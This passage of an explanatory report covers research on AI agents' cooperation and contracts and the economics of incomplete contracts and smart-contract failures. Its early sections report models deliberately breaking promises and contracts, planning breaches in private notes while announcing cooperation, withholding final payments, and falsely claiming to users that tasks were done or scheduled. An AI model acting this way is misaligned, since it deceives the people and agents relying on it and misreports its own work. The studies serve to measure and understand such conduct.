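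This figure probably overstates how readily agents break agreements. The researchers assigned the promises and tested every possible combination, so a model often faced a promise it would have had no reason to make. Many breaches also did no harm. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without making the group worse off, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain came at the group's expense. When explaining their choices, the models usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise, although the prompt had asked only for brief reasoning.

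In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in one game and 15% in another. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62% of its promises, and Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10% and 99%. In the games with the most broken promises, the agents had already written more than 90% of the breaches into their private plans.

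Agents can break their promises often and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others help pay for it. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if everybody orders the cheap dish and 2 if everybody orders the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents repeatedly promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and got 2. The Llama agents broke their promises just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they got almost 3.

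Some models broke fewer promises once they had seen the results. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 never improved in this game. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated the announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. A company that has tested its agent only against copies of that agent therefore knows little about how someone else's agent will treat a promise.

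### A catering contract with no enforcement

Unlike an announcement of a single move, a contract usually gives each side duties over time. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a caterer supplies pizza, pasta and soup to a customer for 11 weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks and the caterer delivers in the even ones, so the last payment is due after the last delivery. Each side can see what the other has paid or delivered. Nobody enforces the contract, and the sides can't communicate or renegotiate once it begins.

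The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them only to maximise their own payoff. To test whether the models kept contracts, separately from how they negotiated them, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts. The main partner was a program that complied until the model broke the contract and then stopped dealing with that model. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of the games, depending on the model and its role. The table shows the results for models playing the caterer.

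| Caterer | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| **Complying program** | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Even the complying program fails now and then, because ingredients can spoil or go missing.

The 90% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. It typically received all the food and then withheld the final payment, when there was no later delivery to lose. This is the problem of a known end date, and it arose without anyone explaining the reasoning to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff was 366, only about 6.5% more than the 344 earned by a program that complied. If the last instalment had been in escrow, the model could not have withheld it.

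The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95% as when it was 55%, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, the researchers classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate. One caterer, run by Claude Opus 5, delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then calculated that giving up the payments would be cheaper than cooking.

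The rate of breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the researchers added a ban on breaking the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again. The customers' payoffs fell towards that of the complying program, as expected if their extra profit had come from cheating. The caterers' payoffs fell well below that level, so they lost more than they had gained by cheating. An agent that has to keep its agreements must also plan carefully enough to do so without losing much profit, and these models were worse at this than a program built for the task.

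This supports the suspicion that Huang and colleagues found so much cooperation under unenforced contracts because their prompts asked for it. But a trading partner can't normally see the other agent's prompt. The "institutional incentives" in ContractSim were also only sentences in a prompt. ContractSim therefore shows that a model responds when its principal says the relationship will continue, but does not show that it responds to a real lawsuit or loss of business.

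The models were better at protecting themselves. Against a partner that never performed, they stopped performing too in at least 89.5% of the games where this came up, though some were slow to stop. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 on average before it gave up on a customer that never paid, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4. GPT-5.6 Sol waited for payment and lost nothing.

### Promises that agents cannot keep

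An agent may also break an agreement because making it was a mistake. In another part of the ContractSim study, the three models negotiated their own catering contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. When conditions were stable or varied only a little, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

The models did much worse under high uncertainty. In these versions, ingredient prices fluctuated, up to half of an order could fail to arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient could spoil in a week. Only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. Seven did in an easier version where the customer valued the food more highly and the caterer started with more money. A simple rule-based negotiator that started with high demands and conceded as the deadline approached generally found better contracts than the models,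 and its advantage grew with the uncertainty.

Contingency clauses could have helped. The parties could agree that the caterer may substitute dishes of equal value, that a shortfall carries over to the next delivery, that the customer may deduct it from the next payment, or that a breach ends the deal. According to the researchers' calculations, such clauses can give both sides more without making a contract harder to fulfil. The models added them only when the prompt encouraged it, and the resulting contracts were hardly more complete or more likely to succeed. The models also did not keep the ready-made contracts more faithfully when these had more contingency clauses.

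The caterers also offered things they could not reliably supply. Depending on the model, between 11% and 31% of their proposals were infeasible, compared with less than 4% of the customers' proposals. Only the caterer knew how often ingredients spoiled or failed to arrive, so the customer had no good way to spot an unrealistic offer. A customer that received too little food would have found it hard to tell whether the caterer had been unlucky or had acted in bad faith.

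Other promises fail because the agent doesn't have the tools to keep them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises to remind the user of something tomorrow, although it can't run again until the user writes to it. The study tested four small open-weight models and the much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol on 293 such requests. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, the small ones made an empty promise or falsely claimed success in 45.9% of their replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so its figure is less certain.

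Giving the models a scheduling tool did not fully solve the problem. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised an action without making the tool call needed to carry it out. The models made these promises to users, but an agent could just as easily sign an empty promise to another agent, and the signature would be valid. Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's tools and when it can run, so the other party could ask for proof of both before signing. Tang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that rewrites suspect replies before the user sees them. It removed most of the failures but also caused some unnecessary refusals.

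### Payments that software enforces

Agents do much better when software carries out the terms. In an early test, *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents built on GPT-4 a simple commitment device. Before each round, one agent could propose a penalty for uncooperative play, and the others voted on it. If they accepted, the game's code collected the penalty at the end of the round and shared it among the other players.

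In the prisoner's dilemma, presented as two firms setting prices, a firm that kept to the contract and set a low price would earn 20. A firm that broke the contract by setting a high price would earn 30 but pay a penalty of 15, leaving it with 15, so keeping to the contract was the better choice. Total earnings rose from 20 without the device to 60 with it. Total earnings also rose by 40% in a game in which players contribute to a shared fund.

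The third game, called Harvest, was harder. Players pick apples that grow back faster when there are others nearby, so picking the last few in an area benefits the picker but hurts everyone later. The penalty for picking in sparse areas raised total rewards by 33% and made the apples last about 18 rounds instead of 13. When Yan and colleagues let the agents choose their contracting partners and the contract's length, the agents did worse, apparently because they could not handle the extra choices. The experiments were small, with ten runs of each simple game and five of each version of Harvest, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

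*CoopEval*, a larger study from April 2026, compares six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games in which each player does better by being selfish, even though all would gain if they cooperated. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and a game with a shared fund. In the third, an investor decides whether to trust a business partner who may keep the returns. In the fourth, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other until neither makes much money.

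Under the contract mechanism, every player proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions, such as a payment from anyone who defected to anyone who cooperated. The players voted, and the winning proposal took effect if all of them accepted it. They then chose their actions, and the software made the payments. *CoopEval* compares this with three alternatives:

- Mediation let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read, and which could cooperate only if the others had handed over their decisions too.
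- Repetition had the same players meet again and again.
- Reputation gave players a new partner each round, together with a record of that partner's earlier games.

The scores in the table are average payoffs, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The second column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models spread through the population.

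| | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation: partner's past games** | 0.32 | not applicable |
| **Reputation: also the past games of earlier partners** | 0.23 | not applicable |

Without a mechanism such as contracts, competition between models eliminates the little cooperation there is. Competition increases cooperation when models can make contracts, because the models that accept good contracts and respond to them also earn the most.

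### Why the contracts work

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier illustrates the reason. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the contract makes each player pay 3 to the other whenever the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only A cooperates, B pays A 3 and is left with 5 − 3 = 2.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
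| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does. Defecting would get A only 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both cooperate. Both can foresee this, which gives them a reason to accept the contract. Any payment above 2 would work, because 2 is the most a player can gain by defecting without the contract.

Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* is the general result mentioned earlier, that contracts can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. No player can gain by departing from the plan at any stage, including when players propose contracts and vote on them. The proof uses the same kind of contract as the example, with a payment larger than any gain a player could make by changing its action. Mediation can sustain the same outcomes. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can too, if the players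 are likely enough to keep playing.

The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach that outcome. Rejecting the contract and defecting is also stable if everyone expects the others to do the same. In theory, all the mechanisms in the table can support full cooperation, though the first form of reputation can do so only under a weaker definition of stability. Yet their scores range from 0.23 to 0.80, so much depends on how the models behave.

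More importantly for real-world agreements, both the theorem and the experiment assume that the software detects every action, can attach a payment of any size to it, and always collects. In the condition *p* × *L* ≥ *G*, this means the chance of punishment *p* is 1 and the players can set the loss *L* as high as they like. A model that accepts the contract and then defects can't refuse to pay. The score of 0.80 therefore measures whether the models can write sensible contracts and respond to them, not whether they would honour one voluntarily. It also doesn't show how well they would handle contracts about hidden effort. Huang and colleagues found that selfish agents did poorly on those even with enforcement.

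Most of the models could write a suitable contract. In the shared-fund game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation the best choice whatever the other players did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only half to two thirds of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players usually recognised it and voted for it.

A contract that secures cooperation can still divide the gains unevenly, and automatic enforcement holds agents to it even when the terms are bad for them. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, because other players were paying it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the shared-fund game, it earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results varied a lot between the three repetitions.

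### Coded terms and ordinary language

Wyse and colleagues compare promises with enforced contracts in the chip-trading game described earlier, which they call CT-Bench. The board has 16 squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and the goal. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and every remaining chip is worth 5.

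Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B) each played against a copy of itself in the version of the game where players make non-binding promises to pay for each other's later moves. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, but Haiku 4.5 failed to keep only 1% and Qwen3-30B failed to keep 94%. Some of these failures may have happened only because a player had run out of the right chips.

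The researchers then let the players negotiate one of two kinds of contract before the first move. For a coded contract, as described earlier, a language model drafted a list of who would supply chips for which squares, both players accepted it, and the software carried it out. For a natural-language contract, the software kept the players' whole conversation instead of a list. Before each move, a model acting as judge read the conversation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the software transferred the chip. Qwen3-235B did both the drafting and the judging.

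On 20 of the boards, each player needed two chips from the other to reach the goal. The table shows how the players did on those boards.

| | No contract | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players finished** | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| **Further promises proposed per game** | not given | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| **Further promises accepted per game** | not given | 1.4 | 0.7 |

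Surprisingly, an enforced contract in ordinary language did worse than no contract at all. The judge does not seem to be the cause, since Wyse and colleagues found its rulings highly accurate. The terms were also no less generous, since both forms of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed 2, so both contracts were incomplete and the players had to make further deals during the game.

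Players with a coded contract usually went on to make those deals, while players with a natural-language contract often thought they already had what they needed. The latter cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals of further deals, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts. The researchers think the natural-language contract anchored players' decisions too strongly and discouraged them from trading. This is probably partly because players with a coded contract could count the squares on a short list, while the others had only a long conversation to go by. If so, the advantage of coded contracts may come from having a clear final text that both sides confirm, and a well-drafted contract in plain English might work just as well.

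The coded contracts mainly helped whichever player depended more on the other. On another 40 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. A coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for more in return, but the models tended to agree on an equal number of squares each. The deals were much less equal in a third form of contract, in which the players promised each other points instead of chips. On 39% of these boards, only one player received anything.

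Every model played each board once under each type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. Each column of the table covers 120 pairs of model and board (six models on 20 boards), so differences of 15 or 18 percentage points are unlikely to be pure chance. For most individual models, though, a column covers only 20 games, which is too few to tell whether that model does better with code.

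### Comparing the three designs

The three recent benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so nobody should read their headline numbers as measurements of the same thing.

| | *CoopEval* | ContractSim | CT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Payments tied to actions | Supply contract in ordinary language | Promises, coded terms, or terms in ordinary language |
| **Enforcement** | Software | None, but the partner could stop dealing | None for promises; software for contracts, sometimes guided by a judge |
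| **Partner** | All six models | Mainly programs | A copy of the same model |
| **Age of the models** | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 | 2025 |

ContractSim is the best evidence that agents told only to maximise their payoff will break a contract when doing so increases that payoff, but it did not test enforced contracts for comparison. *CoopEval* compares enforced contracts with a game in which players could not make promises, so part of the improvement could in principle come from discussing a plan. CT-Bench helps to rule that out, because players with coded and natural-language contracts had the same chance to talk before the game, and only those with coded contracts did better than players with no contract.

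In all three studies, the software accurately records who defected, how many pizzas arrived and which chips changed hands. Enforcement in a real market would miss some breaches and punish some honest agents, so the results for enforced contracts are probably too favourable. The results without enforcement may be too unfavourable, because the agents had no principal whom a court could order to pay and no reputation to carry into the next deal.

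All the models in CT-Bench date from 2025, and *CoopEval* includes GPT-4o from May 2024. Newer models are better at planning, so the older models' failures to notice a missing square or write a sound contract may be weak evidence about current agents. Newer models are not clearly better at keeping promises, since GPT-4o, the oldest model in *CoopEval*, was the only one there that often cooperated without an incentive. The three models in ContractSim are the most recent in any of these benchmarks. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never wasted money on a customer that didn't pay, but it also withheld the last payment most often. A model that understands its incentives better will gain more from enforced contracts, but it will also find more chances to profit by breaking unenforced ones.

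## Can an agreement cover events nobody foresaw?

The games in those benchmarks have few rules, and the researchers listed the possible moves in advance, so a contract can cover every case. Agents that trade in a real market will eventually meet an event that nobody listed.

### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) sets out the three explanations economists usually give for a gap in a contract: the parties did not foresee the event, they foresaw too many events to list, or they could have written the event down but a court could not have verified it.

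The data sale can go wrong in each of these ways. A regulator might ban the data a week before delivery, though neither agent had considered a ban. The file might also arrive late, incomplete or full of duplicates, in thousands of combinations that each justify a different price. Both agents know this, but they leave most of the combinations out because describing them isn't worth the effort. And, as in the format example, the buyer's customers may switch to new software, and no court or program could detect it.

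A cheap and tireless drafter can help with the thousands of defects, and better evidence can help with the switch, but neither helps with the ban. Tirole's own example of an unforeseen situation is the lecture on which *Incomplete Contracts* is based. He agreed to give it without thinking through what it would contain, and nobody had precisely defined what a proper lecture on the topic would be.

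### A contract about payoffs instead of events

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) makes the best argument that such gaps need not matter. People care about events only because events affect their payoffs. So if the parties can foresee the payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

Suppose the buyer knows that next year one particular data set will be worth 100 to it and every other data set will be worthless. Neither agent can tell which one, or even what kinds of data will exist by then. They sign a contract under which the seller will describe and offer one data set next year. The buyer will either accept it and pay 75, or reject it and pay nothing.

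Next year both agents can see which data set the buyer needs. The buyer would accept that one, because it gains 25, and reject any other. The seller can predict this, so it spends 60 on the right data and earns 15. Both sides do as well as in the original sale, under a contract that does not describe the data. In Maskin and Tirole's version of this example, the buyer pays the full value and the parties divide the gains with a payment in advance. With a price of 100, the seller would pay the buyer 25 at signing.

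Their general method works for more complicated choices. The parties number the possible actions without describing them, and agree which combination of payoffs they want in each case. After the event, one party announces what the actions are, which number each one has, and what each is worth to both parties. The other party can accept or challenge the announcement.

Fines keep the announcements honest. Suppose the data is worth 100 to the buyer, but the buyer claims it is worth only 60 and the seller challenges the claim. The buyer pays the seller a large fine and then chooses between getting the data for free and getting 61 in cash. It takes the data, which proves that it lied. If the data had really been worth 60 to the buyer, it would have taken the cash, the challenge would have failed, and the seller would have had to pay a third party twice the fine it had just received. With large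 enough fines, the buyer does best to tell the truth and the seller does best not to challenge a true claim, so neither pays a fine.

This is a revelation mechanism, like the surcharge in the format example but much more general. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under their assumptions, parties who cannot describe future events can do as well as parties who can. They also show that the parties rarely need to go through the full set of announcements and challenges. One side can propose an action and the other can accept it, because both know what would happen if they went through the full procedure.

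The method would suit software in some respects. Two agents could exchange the messages in seconds, lock up deposits to cover the fines, and keep a log of who announced what.

### What the parties still have to foresee

The agents need to know how good or bad the results could be and how likely each result is, but they don't need to know what might cause them. In the earlier contract at a price of 75, suppose there is a 30% chance that something, whether a ban or anything else, will make every data set worthless to the buyer after the seller has spent its 60. The sale is still worth making, since it produces 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 on average. But at a price of 75 the seller can expect 0.7 × 75 − 60 = −7.5, so it should ask for at least 60 / 0.7, or about 86.

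If the seller's agent estimates the chance at 5%, it expects a profit of 11.25 and signs at 75. The contract then works as designed, but the seller loses money on average. No mechanism for reporting payoffs afterwards can correct a wrong estimate the agent made before signing.

Current agents seem to make such mistakes. When supplies were very uncertain, most pairings of models in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* agreed on contracts that did not benefit both sides, even though the simulation included only a few kinds of mishap. Nobody seems to have tested agents on Maskin and Tirole's procedure itself.

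Agents face a further difficulty that people trading for themselves do not, because the payoffs belong to their principals. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that a principal cannot spell out every edge case, and that an agent may misread the instructions it does get. An agent choosing between a data set and 61 in cash must know which its principal would prefer, in a situation the principal has never thought about. If it guesses wrong, it can lose the fine even though it meant to be honest.

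Maskin and Tirole also assume that the two sides agree on the probabilities when they sign, that both see what has happened, and that an outsider can check whether a proposed action is possible. Their result fails for some kinds of useful evidence. In one of their examples, a worker produces blue widgets when working hard and red ones when not. A contract that mentions colour can reward hard work precisely. Parties who did not foresee the colours cannot make up for this later, because neither side's payoff depends on colour, so their choices between payoffs cannot reveal it. An agent's logs could contain evidence of this kind, such as a record of how many entries it checked.

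Evidence poses another problem. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) observe in *Contractibility Design* that to prove a breach, a party normally has to show what the other side did, not just that it suffered a loss itself. A contract about payoffs therefore still requires proof of conduct.

The procedure also relies on outcomes that both sides would like to avoid, such as the buyer rejecting good data. If the buyer can reject the data and then offer 50 for it, the seller is no better off than it was without the procedure. The buyer must also be unable to keep a copy of the data it rejects. Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts stay incomplete, a result that depends on the parties being free to renegotiate.

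Maskin and Tirole criticized economists' habit of assuming that people cannot describe the future but can calculate its consequences perfectly. They did not conclude that gaps are harmless in practice. They thought a better explanation of real contracts would have to start from limited rationality. An explanation of contracts between AI agents probably has to start there too, though the agents' forecasts can at least be tested before anyone relies on them.

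### Does cheap drafting make contracts complete?

AI might instead write contracts that cover far more events than human lawyers have time to describe. Shahidi and colleagues predict that AI agents could find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, but they do not measure how complete the resulting contracts are.

Lower drafting costs would not necessarily lead to contracts that cover every possible event. *AI and the law* (2024) gives the example of Quincy, who is buying a used van and can hire a lawyer to plan for possible problems. Each further clause saves him some trouble later but costs more than the one before, because the lawyer finds the obvious gaps first. Quincy stops when another clause would cost more than it saves. If AI halves the cost of every clause, he will add more clauses before reaching that point.

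Corrao and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by separating two kinds of cost. Parties incur front-end costs before anything happens, in foreseeing situations, deciding what each side should do in them and drafting the terms. They incur back-end costs afterwards, in proving what happened. In the model, a supplier's performance can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, and the buyer can punish a breach only if the evidence distinguishes the actual performance from what was promised.

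If there are any front-end costs, however small, the best contract divides the scale into a limited number of grades. Suppose a grade covers a stretch of the scale of width *t*. Splitting it in two improves incentives slightly, with a gain proportional to *t*³. The cost is proportional to *t*², because the contract must now distinguish every level in the upper half from every level in the lower half. As grades get narrower, the gain shrinks faster than the cost, so eventually another split isn't worth making.

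Suppose that grades divide a scale from 0 to 1, and that splitting a grade of width *t* brings a gain of 10 × *t*³ at a cost of *t*². The gain exceeds the cost only if the grade is wider than 0.1, so a buyer that keeps halving grades ends up with 16. If AI makes the distinctions a thousand times cheaper, the threshold drops to 0.0001 and the buyer ends up with about 16,000 grades.

If back-end costs are the only costs, however, the best contract normally distinguishes every level of performance, even when proof is expensive. The buyer pays only to prove what suppliers actually do, not to draw distinctions that may never matter.

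The number of grades also has an upper limit that does not depend on how much money is at stake. Corrao and colleagues think this may explain why contracts worth billions still contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care".

The theorem is compatible with the prediction that AI will make contracts much more detailed. Corrao and colleagues call a contract coarse if it has a finite number of grades, so a contract with 16,000 grades counts as coarse, though few people would find it vague. But drafting is only one part of front-end costs. An agent can write a clause with almost no effort and still need an hour of its principal's time to find out what the clause should require. The model also assumes that the buyer knows the whole scale in advance, so it does not cover an event like the ban, which is not on any scale the parties had in mind.

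*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) infers from theory that cheap drafting should make contracts more complete, then raises several doubts. Computers may not be able to specify every contingency, and courts may not accept an agent's logs or explanations as proof. Rinehart also suspects that American courts would reject contracts drafted by AI agents because only lawyers may practise law. This last objection seems less serious, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already lets programs form contracts for the people who use them.

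So far, easy drafting has not produced thorough contracts on its own. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found a shortage of contingency clauses. Longer contracts also leave more room for mistakes, which matter most when software carries out the terms and nobody can interpret a clause by its purpose.

### Three smart contracts that ran as written

In spring 2016, an investment fund called The DAO raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly 14% of all the ether in existence. It ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and under its terms the code took priority over any description in words. The code let investors leave the fund with their share of the money. But it paid out each share before it finished updating its records, so in June an attacker was able to collect the same share repeatedly and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

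Every withdrawal followed the code. The fault was foreseeable, since programmers had publicly discussed this type of mistake shortly before the attack, but the people who wrote and funded the contract had not provided for it.

Another coded rule prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. The DAO's own code could not reverse the withdrawals, so Ethereum's developers used the time to prepare a new version of the network's software, which moved the fund's ether to a program that refunded investors. Most of the people running the network adopted it on 20 July 2016, changing the ledger underneath the DAO. A minority objected and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still count.

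Parity Technologies made digital wallets for groups, such as companies with several directors. The code let ether leave a wallet only when enough of its owners had signed. Hundreds of wallets relied on one shared program for this, and its designers had not expected an outsider to take control of the program. In November 2017 a user did so, apparently by accident, and then deleted it. The wallets still held about 514,000 ether, worth around $150 million at the time, but no longer had any code that could send it.

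Nobody had stolen anything, so a rescue would have taken nothing from anyone. In 2018 a developer at Parity proposed restoring the deleted program by changing Ethereum's software. A majority opposed this in a vote weighted by ether holdings, and the network never adopted it. Some opponents did not want to bail out the users of a faulty product, and many feared another split like the one in 2016. The frozen money was also only about half a percent of all ether, which meant that far fewer people than in 2016 had a personal interest in getting it back.

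*Smart contracts and transaction costs* predicts this sort of outcome. A blockchain changes when enough of its participants agree, so changes will tend to suit the majority, which may ignore a minority with a good case. A trader's chance of rescue therefore depends on how many others share the loss as well as on the merits of the claim.

The lending system MakerDAO issued loans in Dai, a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Borrowers had to deposit ether worth at least 150% of the loan. If the ether's value fell below that level, the program auctioned it, kept enough to cover the debt and a 13% penalty, and returned the rest. A borrower who owed 100 Dai and had deposited ether worth 140 should have got about 27 back.

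The auction rule gave the ether to the highest bidder and set no minimum price, which works as long as several people bid. On 12 March 2020, during the panic at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value. So many people tried to use Ethereum at once that fees rose sharply and most of the automated bidders could not get their bids in. A few bidders won with bids of zero and received ether worth about $8.3 million. Many borrowers lost their whole deposit, and the system ended up more than $5 million short.

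The holders of MakerDAO's voting tokens decided how to respond. They lengthened the auctions, then created new tokens and sold them to cover the shortfall, which reduced the value of their own share. But later that year they voted against compensating the borrowers, a cost the voters would have had to bear.

A rule about outcomes might have prevented two of these losses even though nobody had predicted the cause. The DAO could have barred any investor from ever taking out more than one share, and MakerDAO could have barred any auction from selling ether for less than half its market price. This is a modest version of Maskin and Tirole's idea, because such rules describe results without specifying the events that lead to them.

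*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes the Credible Layer, a system in which developers list states that must never occur. The operator who orders transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would lead to a forbidden state. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. Like the clauses in Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, these rules protect only against results that someone thought to forbid. They can also do harm in conditions the developers did not expect. For example, in a real collapse of ether's price, a rule setting a minimum sale price might stop MakerDAO from selling ether while it was still worth something.

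### Letting someone decide later

Parties can also accept that gaps will appear and choose in advance who will fill them. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* distinguishes between adjustments that the parties program themselves, such as a clause that halts the contract, and adaptation by an outsider such as a judge. Smart contracts allow the first but are designed to prevent the second. The common remedies all let some person or institution intervene, and the parties then have to trust whoever that is.

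**Default terms** apply to situations a contract does not cover. American sales law, for instance, supplies a reasonable price if the parties have not settled one, and may excuse a seller if delivery becomes impracticable because of an event both sides had assumed would not happen. A marketplace for AI agents could have a default rule that the buyer pays half the seller's costs if a regulator bans the goods before delivery. In the data sale, the buyer and the seller would then lose 30 each, instead of the seller losing the full 60.

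People who write default terms can learn from thousands of deals, so they will know about many events that would surprise any two traders. After March 2020, for example, anyone writing standard terms for automated auctions knew to ask what happens if nobody can bid. But the parties must trust whoever writes the terms to be fair, and a marketplace that depends on large buyers for its fees may write defaults that favour them. Standard terms also spread mistakes to every agreement that uses them. The Parity wallets, for example, all failed at once because they shared a standard component.

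Broad duties such as good faith and reasonable care leave the details to an adjudicator. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas, 2023) describes the choice between vague standards and precise rules as central to contract theory and practice. In the traditional account, the parties weigh the cost of drafting a precise rule against the cost of enforcing a vague one. A standard saves work at the start because the parties don't have to decide how it applies to situations that may never arise.

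A duty of good faith would have covered The DAO, since few judges would accept that emptying a fund is an honest way to leave it. It is less clear that the winning bidders in MakerDAO's auctions did anything wrong, because bidders are supposed to try to pay as little as possible. The duty would not have helped the owners of the Parity wallets, because no one had their money and a judge could not have ordered anyone to return it.

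If an agreement imposes a broad duty, the parties rely on the adjudicator to use good judgement and not to mistake bad luck for bad faith once it knows how things turned out. The adjudicator also needs power over the assets or over somebody who controls them.

**Control rights** let one party decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. Tirole defines a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of actions, so the parties can adjust how much they entrust to each other by enlarging or shrinking the set. Suppose the contract for the data lets the buyer order any change that costs the seller up to 10. The seller's profit of 15 can then fall no lower than 5, so the seller can still sign.

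The buyer's agent might use this right to order a change that is worth 2 to the buyer but costs the seller 10. If the buyer has to reimburse the seller, it will order only changes worth more than they cost. But then the seller can exaggerate its costs unless somebody checks them. A limit of 10 is also too low to help with a large surprise. Without a limit, the buyer could threaten to order ruinous changes unless the seller cut its price, which would bring back the hold-up problem.

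**A power to pause** lets someone stop a smart contract while people work out what has gone wrong. Elem and Talmon collected 705 attacks and failures on blockchains between 2016 and 2026. In 601 of them, somebody could in principle have intervened to limit the damage, and in 130 somebody did. Losses in those 601 cases came to $9.6 billion. For 52 interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify who acted, how quickly and with what result.

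| Who could intervene | Typical time to contain the problem | Cases | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A few people with special keys** | About 30 minutes | 38 | 38% |
| **An appointed council** | 60 to 90 minutes | 9 | 54% |
| **A vote or network-wide agreement** | Days to weeks | 5 | 88% |

The last row contains only five cases, and most of them concerned recovering money after someone else had already stopped the losses, so it does not show that votes are the best way to stop an attack. Even half an hour is too slow for some attacks, which begin and end within a single transaction.

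Elem and Talmon weigh speed against trust with a simple formula. Leaving aside the disruption that a pause causes to other users, the expected cost of an arrangement is

*C* + *p* × *T* × *D*,

where *C* is the standing cost of having to trust whoever holds the power, *p* is the probability of an attack, *T* is the time needed to stop it and *D* is the damage per hour. Take the buyer with a thousand purchases under way and 75,000 in escrow. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that drains 20,000 an hour. Key-holders who act within half an hour limit the loss to 10,000, whereas a vote that takes three days comes too late to save anything. The faster arrangement saves 65,000 in one year out of fifty, or 1,300 a year on average. The buyer should prefer it unless trusting the key-holders costs more than that.

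The risk of trusting the key-holders depends on what else the keys can do. If the keys can also move money, a dishonest key-holder or a thief who copies them could take all 75,000, and a yearly risk of just under 2% that this happens would cancel out the benefit. If the keys can only pause, nobody can use them to steal, but a key-holder could still freeze the seller's 75 and ask for a fee to release it. According to Elem and Talmon, MakerDAO abandoned its emergency shutdown partly because of the risk that somebody would trigger it maliciously.

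One way to limit this risk is to let the power expire. The exchange Balancer gave its operators a fixed period in which they could pause each pool of assets. In November 2025 an attacker used a flaw in the pools' calculations to take more than $100 million. The operators paused the newer pools and contained the loss there, but the period had ended for the older ones, so nobody could stop the withdrawals from them.

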